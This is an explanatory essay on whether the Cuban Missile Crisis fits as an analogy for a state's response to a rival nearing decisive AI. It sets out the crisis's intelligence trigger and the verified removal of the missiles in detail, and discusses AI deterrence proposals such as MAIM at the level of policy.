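# The Cuban Missile Crisis as an analogy for a rival's approach to decisive AI, and where it fails

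## The analogy and the two questions it must answer

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a thirteen-day confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, and probably the nearest the two came to nuclear war. Some writers on artificial intelligence now compare it to a hypothetical crisis in which one great power learns that another is close to building AI so capable that its owner could dictate terms to everyone else, and must decide whether to confront the rival while it still can. The analogy is appealing because in 1962 the United States found out in time and made a stand, and the threat went away.

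In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, a communist-ruled island about 90 miles from Florida. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy learned of the pictures two days later and spent most of a week secretly debating with a group of advisers, the Executive Committee or ExComm, whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or try something milder. On 22 October he told the public about the missiles, demanded their removal, and ordered the navy to stop ships bringing more weapons. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

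### Why a rival's AI could look like a sudden shift in power

In the AI version of the analogy, the missiles are replaced by decisive AI, meaning AI that would give the state controlling it a decisive strategic advantage. Writers on AI rivalry now use that term for a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist the state that holds it. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The usual candidate for decisive AI is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states flatly in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

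*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. Only a "strategic monopoly" is decisive in the strict sense, because it would neutralise the deterrent too. It could come from AI that locates submarines, finds every mobile missile launcher, or runs a defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

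The suddenness is supposed to come from a feedback loop that Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion: AI systems carry out AI research with little or no human work, so that progress speeds up further progress. In their illustration, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and 10,000 copies of it provide, on paper, the labour of a million researchers. The argument would hold even if very little of that labour turned into progress, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

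Faster research could turn a modest lead into an alarming one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an April 2025 post, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A rival can hope to tolerate that gap while research moves at an ordinary pace. But if the leader's research speeds up tenfold and the follower's does not, the leader will make as much progress in six months as it would have made in five years at the ordinary pace. The think tank IAPS describes this widening in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and adds that a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI work while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

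Whether any of this would happen is disputed. Wildeford and Delaney themselves doubt that superintelligence means domination. Progress might be gradual. A rival might steal the finished system, because its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) can be copied like any other file. Nuclear forces might survive AI-enabled attacks if states harden them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest.

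But leaders act on what they believe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions are enough to raise the risk of a great-power war: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. The same assumptions would also make the United States want to race. Mazarr grants that perceptions count at least as much as reality, but he sees little sign so far that Washington or Beijing thinks a moment of strategic defeat is near.

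The historian Niall Ferguson is more worried in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He discusses Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found flaws that had gone unnoticed for up to 27 years in widely used software. He writes that for at least six months the United States has such a model and China does not, and that Xi Jinping might reasonably suppose Washington will act before China catches up. That fear can arise before anyone has superintelligence. However, this is Ferguson's interpretation, and he offers no direct evidence that Xi thinks this way.

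### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what

Most writers who bring up the crisis use only part of it, usually the danger. Wildeford and Delaney open by warning that within a decade the race for superintelligence could set off confrontations "more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis", because the weapons may be more powerful and the rules of engagement would be far less clear. They then compare AI with nuclear deterrence in general. Hendrycks and colleagues give the crisis one sentence, as a reminder of how close the world came to nuclear war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses it to illustrate where the pressure of an arms race can lead. An AI Frontiers commentary of April 2025, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, cites Kennedy's own odds of disaster, "1 in 3 to even", as part of a case against racing. These arguments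 would work almost as well with another near-disaster as the example.

Ferguson compares Cuba to Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He fears a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" in which China asserts control over the island to get the factories. Taiwan matches Cuba more closely than a computer program does, because it is an island that two superpowers care about. But the dispute would be over the supply of chips, and China, the power that is behind, would make the first move. Ferguson uses the comparison to argue for détente. He notes that serious arms control came only in the 1970s because the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China has reason to talk now because it is behind and exposed. His argument does not rely on the idea that Washington could discover a Chinese breakthrough and have it removed.

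Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) come closest to that idea in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They suggest that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if it were evident that the rival's best AI systems were already improving themselves rapidly. But they caution that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible, and that it is hard to picture a nuclear-armed state going to war with another over what looks like harmless activity. They borrow the motive from 1962, a readiness to run terrible risks, without claiming that the outcome would be the same.

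So these writers don't argue for the version of the analogy that would matter most to a president, in which a government spots the advance in time and gets it undone. Verification is also an obvious difficulty for that version. A reconnaissance plane can check a ship that is carrying missiles home, but it is much less clear what would convince a frightened government that a rival's laboratory had really stopped. If progress were running in days instead of months, there would be little time to work that out.

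Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that would not require a crisis. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear standoff. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. They might begin with espionage and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Because every state can expect this, none should dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy and say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they urge Washington to make clear that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation. MAIM is a standing threat, whereas 1962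 was a single confrontation, but both depend on a state recognising the dangerous project in time and setting it back by enough to matter.

### How to test an analogy

There are good reasons to distrust a famous parallel. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, takes up a distinction between analogies that help leaders make a decision and analogies that help them sell one, and complains that the second use has displaced the first since the start of the "War on Terror". He also notes that people choose events that everybody knows, especially infamous ones, and the missile crisis is certainly such an event.

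The standard remedy comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986). In Donato's summary in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), decision-makers first separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed. When someone offers a parallel, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May thought that a group which could not name at least three of each needed to discuss the parallel further. In another exercise, "Alexander's Question", they ask what new evidence would change a presumption. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) spells out the step that makes the lists useful, which is asking what each similarity or difference implies.

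The missile crisis is the main success story in Neustadt and May's book. ExComm used analogies sparingly and questioned the ones it used. The comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor held up under that scrutiny and helped turn Kennedy against an immediate strike, while ExComm set aside parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. The crisis deserves at least as much scrutiny when it is itself used as an analogy.

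Any two events differ in countless ways, so the test needs a method for picking out the differences that change the decision. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong offers one in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American choices in Vietnam. He argued that leaders use analogies to judge what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do about it, and that analogies then influence their view of whether the remedy will work, whether it is right and what it risks. The Cuban analogy provides an answer on nearly all of these points. For a government worried about a rival's AI, the most important answers are that leaders will know when the moment has come and that firmness can undo the threat.

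### Trigger and reversal

The likenesses are real. Both cases involve nuclear-armed rivals, a fear that the balance is about to tip, and a suspicion that waiting will make things worse. The differences that critics of the comparison stress, or that follow from what they write about AI, look like this:

| | Soviet missiles in Cuba | A rival's AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Aircraft could photograph the sites | AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall and colleagues); rivals may hide it or misjudge its power (Wildeford and Delaney) |
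| Form of the advance | Discrete: a missile is on the island or it is not | Many small steps, with no obvious threshold for an attack (Mazarr) |
| Location | Forward-deployed, outside Soviet territory | At home, on the rival's own soil |
| Use | Military only | Dual-use: the same chips and knowledge serve civilian purposes |
| Removal | Ships could carry the missiles away | States can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere (Wildeford and Delaney) |

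Both columns need scrutiny. The left one describes the crisis as people remember it, and they may have simplified it over the past sixty years. The right one is partly opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government project to build superintelligence would need a huge facility that satellites could easily observe, and that spies could get into most AI companies with one well-chosen software exploit. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* replies that they underrate how hard it is to see what a rival is doing.

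The first two rows mainly concern the trigger, an observed event that leaders treat as sufficient reason to confront a rival now. In October 1962 the photographs were the trigger. General unease about a rival's progress does not count, however well founded, because it gives leaders no more reason to act this week than last week. The first question is whether a rival's advance towards decisive AI would ever give leaders evidence as clear as the photographs.

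The last row relates to reversal, which means undoing a rival's advance so that the earlier balance of power returns and outsiders can check that it has. Reversal requires more than delay, because sabotage that delays a laboratory by six months leaves its researchers, their knowledge and most likely their determination intact. The second question is therefore whether anyone could reverse an AI advance as cleanly as the Soviet Union seemed to withdraw its missiles.

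Location and dual use complicate both questions. Work that a rival does at home, on equipment that also runs its hospitals and banks, is a poor reason for a showdown, and it is hard to demand that the rival dismantle it. The two questions can still have different answers. A government might have unmistakable proof of a rival's breakthrough but no means of undoing it, or have excellent means of sabotage but never be sure enough to use them.

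Alexander's Question has fairly definite answers for this comparison. Mazarr concedes that his calm view "could all change" if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. Such a threshold would make the trigger more like the one Kennedy had. For reversal, the evidence to look for is a reliable way to confirm that a rival has given up a capability and kept no copy.

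## How the missiles in Cuba became a clear trigger

When the photographs of the launch sites reached Kennedy in October 1962, he already had a standard for judging whether they mattered, because six weeks earlier he had said publicly which weapons in Cuba he would not accept. Declassified records let us follow events from that warning to the crisis almost day by day. The evidence along the way was patchier than the famous photographs suggest.

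### A line drawn in September

On 29 August a U-2 photographed SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. They could not reach American cities, but nobody had seen Soviet missiles of any kind on the island before, and Republican senators were already alleging that nuclear missiles were there. According to *Tuesday, September 4, 1962*, an account of the White House's response, Kennedy had to expect the news to leak to his opponents, so he decided to announce it himself.

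In Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, Kennedy put the number of Soviet technicians in Cuba or on their way at about 3,500. He said he had no evidence of, among other things, organised Soviet combat forces, Soviet bases or "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", and added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise." According to Real Time 1960s' *JFK military action on Cuba unjustified right now* (1962), he promised at a press conference on 13 September to move swiftly if American security required it, but thought military action unjustified for the moment.

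Kennedy's warning was a red line, a limit announced in advance with a threatened response, although he left the response vague. It came too late to deter anyone. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the CIA officer Richard Lehman (1962) estimated that the first large pieces of missile equipment docked on 7 or 8 September, so they must have been at sea when Kennedy first gave the warning. The red line still gave him a reason to act in October.

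### An estimate, a gap and two convoys

Hardly anyone in Washington expected him to need one. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated 19 September, the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They granted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would be a considerable military gain for Moscow, but they thought a submarine base more likely and considered either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Lehman, reviewing the affair in November, wrote that the agencies had been gravely wrong about how much risk the Soviets would accept, and that they had been virtually unanimous.

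The exception was the CIA's director, John McCone. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon on the French Riviera that he found it hard to explain such expensive air defences unless they were there to hide something, perhaps medium-range missiles. He was right about the missiles but apparently wrong about why the air defences were there. Max Holland (2005) notes in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that the Soviets meant the SA-2s to protect the missiles against air attack, and that Khrushchev was counting on camouflage to hide them.

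On the same day senior officials cut back the flights that could have settled the matter. One U-2 had just strayed into Soviet airspace and another had gone down over China, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not want a third incident over Cuba. The officials agreed on four short missions that kept clear of known SA-2 sites, two of them outside Cuban airspace. The CIA launched only if forecasters expected less than 25 percent cloud cover. The missions took 26 days to complete, and Lehman counted bad weather on 20 of them. Because of the flight limits and the weather, no American plane photographed the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana, for 45 days, although a camera could have picked up missile equipment there from about 17 September.

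Lehman found no sign that the September estimate had inhibited decisions about flights. Holland gives it more weight because it restated the conventional wisdom that made the restrictions harder to lift. Either way, the agencies' failure to guess Khrushchev's intentions did less harm than the decision to restrict flights, because a single photograph could correct a wrong guess.

Meanwhile, the clues came from people on the ground, whom analysts had little reason to trust. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. In September 1962, two observers gave more credible reports. One saw a convoy in Havana on the 12th carrying long objects under canvas, and when questioned he said they resembled the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. The other saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on the 17th.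 Analysts concluded that both had probably seen the same convoy, and by 3 October they had asked for photographs of the area.

Kennedy's red line slowed this work down. He had made the difference between offensive and defensive weapons so important that intelligence chiefs feared the effect of a leak, true or false, and barred reports of offensive weapons from their regular publications. Lehman thought that without this ban the president might have heard of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier, though Lehman was far from sure.

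On 9 October officials finally recommended one flight over the area, after an air force colonel put the odds of losing the plane at 1 in 6. Kennedy approved it, but bad weather delayed it until the 14th. The pilot did not follow the planned route, but by luck his route crossed it over San Cristóbal. He took 928 photographs in six minutes.

### How the analysts knew what they were looking at

The film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center on the morning of 15 October, and specialists there identified medium-range ballistic missiles shortly before four that afternoon. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy at 8:45 the next morning, and the formal briefing began shortly before noon.

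In the transcript, John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962* (1962), Kennedy asked how the analysts could tell that this was a medium-range missile. Arthur Lundahl, the head of the centre, answered that they could tell by its length. One encampment held at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long and 9 feet wide. Sidney Graybeal, the CIA's missile specialist, had pictures of similar weapons from Moscow parades for comparison. The shorter-range Soviet missile, the SS-3, was about 68 feet long. The longer-range one was 73 feet long, but the nose cone accounted for four or five feet of that, so it would also match the objects in Cuba if the crews had not yet fitted the cone.

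Measurement narrowed the answer to two missiles, and the difference between them mattered. In a memorandum of the same day, reproduced in CIA's *Crisis, October 16-28, 1962*, analysts calculated that the shorter-range missile could hit seven American bomber and tanker bases from Cuba, while the longer-range one could hit eighteen, as well as Washington. By 18 October they had concluded that the missiles were the longer-range type, the SS-4.

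Analysts also recognised sites by their layout. In the National Security Archive's photographs, a finished SA-2 site forms a Star of David. At Guanajay, near Havana, analysts found launch pads and bunkers that closely resembled Soviet sites for a larger missile, the SS-5, which had a range of 2,200 nautical miles. They identified these as SS-5 sites although no SS-5 was there, and by 28 October they still had not seen one anywhere in Cuba. They could also compare sites with older photographs, such as one of San Cristóbal from 29 August that showed no construction.

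The remaining aid was a set of secret military documents passed on by Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. Histories of the crisis usually mention missile manuals among them. In its collection of records from the crisis, the CIA (1992) acknowledges that many of its evaluations of the missile threat drew on his material. Manuals were useful because Soviet crews followed standard procedures. Regis Heitchue (2022) blames this adherence to standard practice for the Soviets' failure to hide the sites from the air, even though they knew well what a U-2 could do.

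### Readiness estimates and the deadline

Graybeal recalled in an interview with WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that Kennedy's first question was essentially how soon the missiles could fire. On the morning of 16 October, Graybeal told him that they were not ready, but that the crews could ready the one missile already at a launch position in two or three hours if they had checked all the equipment. General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, guessed in a conversation transcribed by Alpha History that the missiles could be operational within two weeks. He was assuming they used solid fuel, but three days later analysts thought they probably burned liquid fuel with nitric acid.

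In the John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, insisted that any air strike had to come before the sites became operational, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy every missile before it could be launched. Rusk was less convinced that this was the critical point, since a Soviet decision to fire would mean general nuclear war anyway. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the United States would ever know the state of the sites well enough to time a strike perfectly.

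Taylor's doubt proved sound. Two intelligence committees and Lundahl's photographic centre tracked the sites in a series of joint papers, since published by the State Department. Their 18 October paper, *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), reported that crews could launch sixteen missiles within 18 hours of an order, and that these missiles "must be considered operational now". By that assessment, McNamara's deadline had passed two days after he set it.

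The analysts then divided readiness into two grades, which they defined in State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962). A site had an *emergency* capability if its crew could launch some missiles when ordered. It had a *full* capability once it could fire its whole first load within about six to eight hours and fire again four to six hours later. The dates kept moving:

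| Site | Paper of 19 October | Paper of 20 October | Paper of 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Cristóbal 1 (SS-4) | Operational now | Full capability possible now | Fully operational |
| San Cristóbal 2 (SS-4) | Operational now | Full capability by 25 October | Fully operational |
| Sagua La Grande, two sites (SS-4) | Within a week | Full capability by 1 November | Fully operational |
| Guanajay 1 (SS-5) | Within six weeks | 1–15 December | Under construction |
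| Guanajay 2 (SS-5) | 15–30 December | 1–15 December | Under construction |

State Department's *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) derives the middle column mostly by comparing one photograph with the next. At San Cristóbal 2, three launchers and five missiles were bunched together in a field. The analysts reasoned that a crew in a hurry to fire would have moved the launchers near their firing positions. At Sagua La Grande, 35 vehicles arrived in the 105 minutes between two camera passes, so the regiment was evidently still moving in. At Guanajay, builders were laying concrete at all four pads of one site and working faster than the analysts had seen at similar sites in the Soviet Union.

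These were good inferences, but they could be several days out, and the estimate for Sagua La Grande was too late, which was the more dangerous kind of error. The analysts had expected full readiness there by 1 November, but in the State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) they judged that all 24 SS-4 launchers in Cuba were fully operational by 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them.

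Historians disagree about how much the timing mattered. Holland quotes Raymond Garthoff, a leading scholar of the crisis, who thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing important. Holland worries more about a later discovery. He argues that if it had come a week to ten days later, Kennedy would have faced missiles that could already be launched, which would have tested his restraint far more severely. The papers of 18 and 20 October support Holland, but they also suggest that there was less time to spare than he allows. Kennedy could think of the missiles as unready for only a few days, which his advisers used to debate alternatives to an immediate attack.

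### What the Americans did not see

US analysts never confirmed that there were nuclear warheads in Cuba. On 16 October Graybeal said that they had looked very hard and found none. The lack of fences reassured McNamara, who could not believe that the Soviets would leave warheads unguarded. For a while analysts suspected that a secure port at Punta Gerardo handled nuclear weapons, but it turned out to handle missile propellant. On 28 October they still had no direct knowledge of warheads, but thought it prudent to assume that the missiles had them.

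They also largely missed the short-range nuclear weapons, which Soviet troops could have used against an invading army. The State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, dated 19 October, mentions one such type, the FROG battlefield rocket, only as a refugee report that no photograph had confirmed. Evidence that emerged after the Cold War puts the number of short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba at roughly 100.

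The count of Soviet personnel was less accurate. On 18 September the CIA raised its estimate to about 4,200 technicians, but Russian accounts published decades later put the whole force at about 42,000. Not all of them had landed by September, but American estimates stayed far too low throughout the crisis. Lehman's review had already criticised the agencies for giving too little weight to the likelihood that Soviet personnel were manning the new installations.

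The Americans could see the large missiles very well but the rest of the Soviet force rather badly. Their poor view of the other forces would have mattered greatly in an invasion, but it did not make the trigger less clear, because Kennedy's red line concerned the missiles.

### The dispute over "offensive" weapons

The wording of the red line was also a problem because the two governments used the word "defensive" differently. The Soviet government announced on 11 September that the arms it was sending to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Kennedy quoted this in his address of 22 October, as printed by Claremont McKenna College, and called it false. Moscow considered a weapon defensive if its purpose was to prevent an attack on Cuba. The American agencies had themselves concluded that this was the Soviets' main aim, and Castro's fears had some basis, since the CIA was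 running a secret campaign to subvert his government. The United States also had about fifteen nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to Soviet territory, and regarded them as defensive.

The missiles posed an unusual dual-use problem. They had no civilian purpose, but the same missile could deter an invasion of Cuba or threaten Washington. The official cable *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* concedes that there was a middle ground in which the character of the build-up was "a matter of interpretation".

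The Il-28, a Soviet light bomber, fell in that middle ground. On 1 August, American intelligence agencies wrote that Moscow might send Cuba a few Il-28s while still limiting itself to defensive weapons. On 19 September, they listed light bombers among the weapons of a more "offensive" character. On 10 October, the CIA received photographs of Il-28 crates on a ship off Cuba, and the news was in the president's intelligence summary the next day. This did not set off a confrontation, and neither had the torpedo boats with 15-mile missiles, even though Kennedy had announced them himself.

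The SS-4 was different because its range was 1,020 nautical miles, and Kennedy could call it offensive without knowing what Khrushchev wanted it for. *Kennedy's radio and television address* of 22 October referred to "large, long-range, and clearly offensive weapons". "Clearly" was too strong for the ordinary meaning of "offensive", and Soviet diplomats could reasonably have asked how the missiles in Turkey were any different. But range was a very practical test, because analysts could work it out by measuring the missiles in photographs.

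### Why the trigger was clear

Kennedy's advisers treated the September warnings as a commitment. On the first morning Rusk suggested that the United States could present a strike as "simply doing what we said we would do". On 22 October Kennedy cited his warnings of 4 and 13 September. Without them he would have had to explain, in the middle of the crisis, why missiles in Cuba were intolerable when Moscow had to put up with missiles in Turkey. The warnings didn't answer that objection, but they meant Khrushchev had gone ahead after a public warning.

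The missiles were also easy to count. One update in the State Department (1962) series adds three newly found missiles and four launchers, for totals of 33 missiles and 23 launchers. Officials could argue about what those numbers meant for the nuclear balance without arguing about whether the missiles existed. Counting missiles also let them avoid the hardest question in the evidence, which was whether the warheads had arrived. When McNamara raised it on 16 October, Bundy replied that the missiles would be no less offensive to the United States without warheads, because nobody could prove the warheads were absent. If Kennedy had drawn his line at warheads, his analysts could not have told him on any day of the crisis that the Soviets had crossed it.

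Kennedy could also show the evidence to people who had no reason to take his word. On 25 October, in the Security Council, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, whether the missiles were there. Zorin would not say, so Stevenson displayed enlarged photographs. Most of the audience, like Kennedy before them, needed experts to interpret the images, but the experts could point to visible objects. The Soviets had also made their claim easier to disprove by issuing a public denial specific enough for a photograph to contradict.

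The most useful point for a comparison with AI may be that Kennedy could act with so much still unknown. He had no proof of the warheads, no agreed date for when the missiles would be ready and no sure explanation of Khrushchev's motives. But a missile 67 feet long without its nose cone was close enough to the danger for him to act on it. A government worried about a rival's AI would need to find something that indicated the danger equally well, and to name it before the rival had it.

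## How the missiles were removed and what the removal left in place

The missiles were so long that analysts could recognise them in October and the US Navy could watch them leave Cuba on the decks of freighters in November. That part of the settlement worked much as people remember it. But the two governments bargained for more than three weeks after the thirteen days of the crisis, the Americans improvised their checks, and Kennedy made a concession that he hid from the public.

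### The terms of 28 October

The public agreement consisted of two letters. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), Kennedy asked Khrushchev to stop work on the bases, make the weapons inoperable and remove them under United Nations supervision. Once the UN had adequate arrangements in place, the United States would lift its naval blockade, which Kennedy called a quarantine, and give assurances against an invasion. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* (1962), Khrushchev replied that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union, and that UN representatives could verify the dismantling. He also said that Soviet officers controlled the weapons, which became important once Castro objected.

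The other term, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, was secret. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would be gone in four or five months. Khrushchev recorded this the next day in a second message, the private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962).

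### How the Americans watched the missiles leave

Soviet crews worked quickly, and photographs taken on 1 November showed that they had dismantled, or were dismantling, every known SS-4 site and had apparently bulldozed the launch pads, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. Work at the SS-5 sites had stopped. But the missiles were no longer at the sites, and nobody in Washington knew where they were.

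UN inspectors might have verified the removal, but Castro refused to let them into Cuba. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister negotiating in New York, proposed instead that the Soviets supply photographs of the dismantled sites and a shipping schedule, and that American ships come alongside the Soviet freighters to see and count the missiles.

In the State Department's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5*, Rusk warned the American negotiators that someone could falsify the time or place of a photograph of an empty site. Inspectors looking from another ship could not entirely rule out "spoofing" either, and he much preferred to put them on board. Still, he thought a view from alongside would give reasonable assurance if it agreed with other evidence and if the Soviets kept all the equipment on or above the main deck. He attached a checklist of eleven kinds of equipment, including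 fuel trailers, launch stands and electronics vans, so that the navy would look for the whole weapon system and not only the missiles.

The Soviets named nine ships carrying 42 missiles, and the inspections began on 8 November. Several captains ignored the agreed route, so Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, told his commanders, "Don't wait -- go find them." The crew of the *Volgoles* refused to uncover their missiles, although a destroyer asked them to by radio, signal light, loudhailer and placard. Two destroyers followed the ship overnight, and in the morning the crew rolled back the canvas on one missile. The crew of the *Labinsk* were more cooperative and told the Americans that everything was on deck and they could see for themselves.

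The Americans saw long cylinders, one of them inside a watertight seal. The State Department's *Telegram 1710 from USUN, November 9* records that the agreed procedures did not allow the Americans to stop a ship or open its hatches. The sightings would have been fairly weak evidence by themselves, but they were much stronger alongside photographs of wrecked launch sites and of equipment moving to the ports.

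The Soviet figure of 42 missiles left some room for suspicion, because on 30 October the Joint Chiefs had estimated that Cuba held 48 medium-range SS-4s and 24 or possibly 32 longer-range SS-5s, at least 30 more in total. The Soviet figure now looks accurate. No SS-5 ever reached the island, and the Nuclear Museum puts the number of SS-4s deployed there at 36. The Soviets also sent 36 warheads for them, so the other six missiles were probably for training. The best reassurance at the time was that American analysts had counted only 33 missiles in one of their October tallies, nine fewer than the Soviets were shipping out, though this also meant that the cameras had missed some.

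Some officials expected a trick. Anderson predicted on 31 October that some missiles would stay behind and that the Soviets would keep building missile sites under better camouflage. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) quotes Rusk wondering aloud the next day whether the promised withdrawal was "a gigantic hoax". Rumours of hidden missiles lasted for months, but by mid-1963 the CIA had seen no sign that the Soviets had brought strategic weapons back.

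### Why Castro's refusal did not wreck the settlement

Castro could block inspections but not the removal of the missiles, because Soviet officers controlled them and Soviet ships carried them away. On 8 November Stevenson complained that Moscow had broken its promise of UN verification. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, Kuznetsov answered that the promise had of course depended on Cuban agreement. This was a convenient excuse, but Washington could accept it because the navy was already counting missiles at sea.

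Counting the missiles at sea did not guard against their return. John McCloy, one of Kennedy's negotiators, told the Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan, in a conversation published by the Wilson Center, that he was struck by how quickly the missiles had gone up and come down. Kennedy shared the worry and wrote to McNamara on 5 November, "We must operate on the presumption that the Russians may try again." So he insisted on continuing the reconnaissance flights, although neither Moscow nor Havana would agree to them and the pilots were in some danger. A pilot had died over Cuba on 27 October, and on 5 November Soviet-built MiG fighters chased two navy planes for about five minutes.

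Kennedy also responded to the missing inspections by weakening his pledge not to invade Cuba, which he had offered in exchange for UN inspection arrangements. On 21 November he dropped his demand for inspection on the ground, but he reserved the right to invade if civil war broke out in Cuba, if Castro sponsored guerrillas elsewhere in Latin America, or if offensive weapons came back. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the two governments argued over a formal text into December, then gave up and jointly told the UN secretary-general that they could not agree.

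That failure probably helped, because a formal treaty would have needed inspection clauses that Castro could block, and McCloy thought that even a signed no-invasion pledge would have to go to the Senate. An informal understanding let each side carry out the main part of the bargain and leave the rest vague. It worked without inspections because the Americans could track the weapons by other means.

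### Bombers and short-range warheads

The two letters left unclear which weapons had to go. Kennedy had referred to "all weapons systems in Cuba capable of offensive use", while Khrushchev had promised to return the arms "which you described as offensive". In November Kennedy insisted that these included the Il-28 bombers. Photographs taken on 1 November showed that Soviet crews had finished assembling one and still had 21 in crates. Khrushchev protested that this was a new demand. He had a point, since the crates had caused no crisis in October, but Kennedy's wording was broad enough to cover bombers.

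On 6 November Kennedy's advisers persuaded him to get the missiles out before the bombers. Khrushchev then gave his "gentleman's word" that the bombers would leave, "not now but later", though he rejected a thirty-day deadline. American forces stayed on alert throughout. As late as 17 November, an eighth of the Strategic Air Command's aircraft were airborne, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stand Down and Conclusion*. On the 19th Kennedy's officials prepared to threaten a harsher and longer quarantine. On the 20th Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers within a month, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine, 23 days after 28 October, the date usually given as the end of the crisis.

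The Americans never saw any of the warheads leave. Kuznetsov told Stevenson on 8 November that the warheads had already gone and that further talk of verifying this was pointless. But his carefully defined terms covered only warheads for the missiles then on their way home. The freighter *Aleksandrovsk* had taken those away, along with 24 warheads for the SS-5 missiles that never arrived. The National Security Archive dates the ship's departure to 3 November, while *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012) dates it to 5 November.

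Another 98 warheads were still on the island. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive list 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for the short-range Luna rockets (the FROGs of the refugee report) and 6 bombs for the Il-28s. Moscow at first intended to leave them all in Cuba. Neither leader's letter had mentioned them. Khrushchev had sent Mikoyan to Havana to calm Castro, and Mikoyan assured the Cubans that "even with ground inspections, it is practically impossible to find the warheads".

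Mikoyan changed his mind because Castro alarmed him. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American planes, and had told his representative at the UN that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that trusting him with the weapons was too risky, and Moscow agreed. On 22 November he told Castro that they would be withdrawn. Castro pleaded with him and suggested hiding the warheads in caves. The warheads left on the *Arkhangelsk* on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

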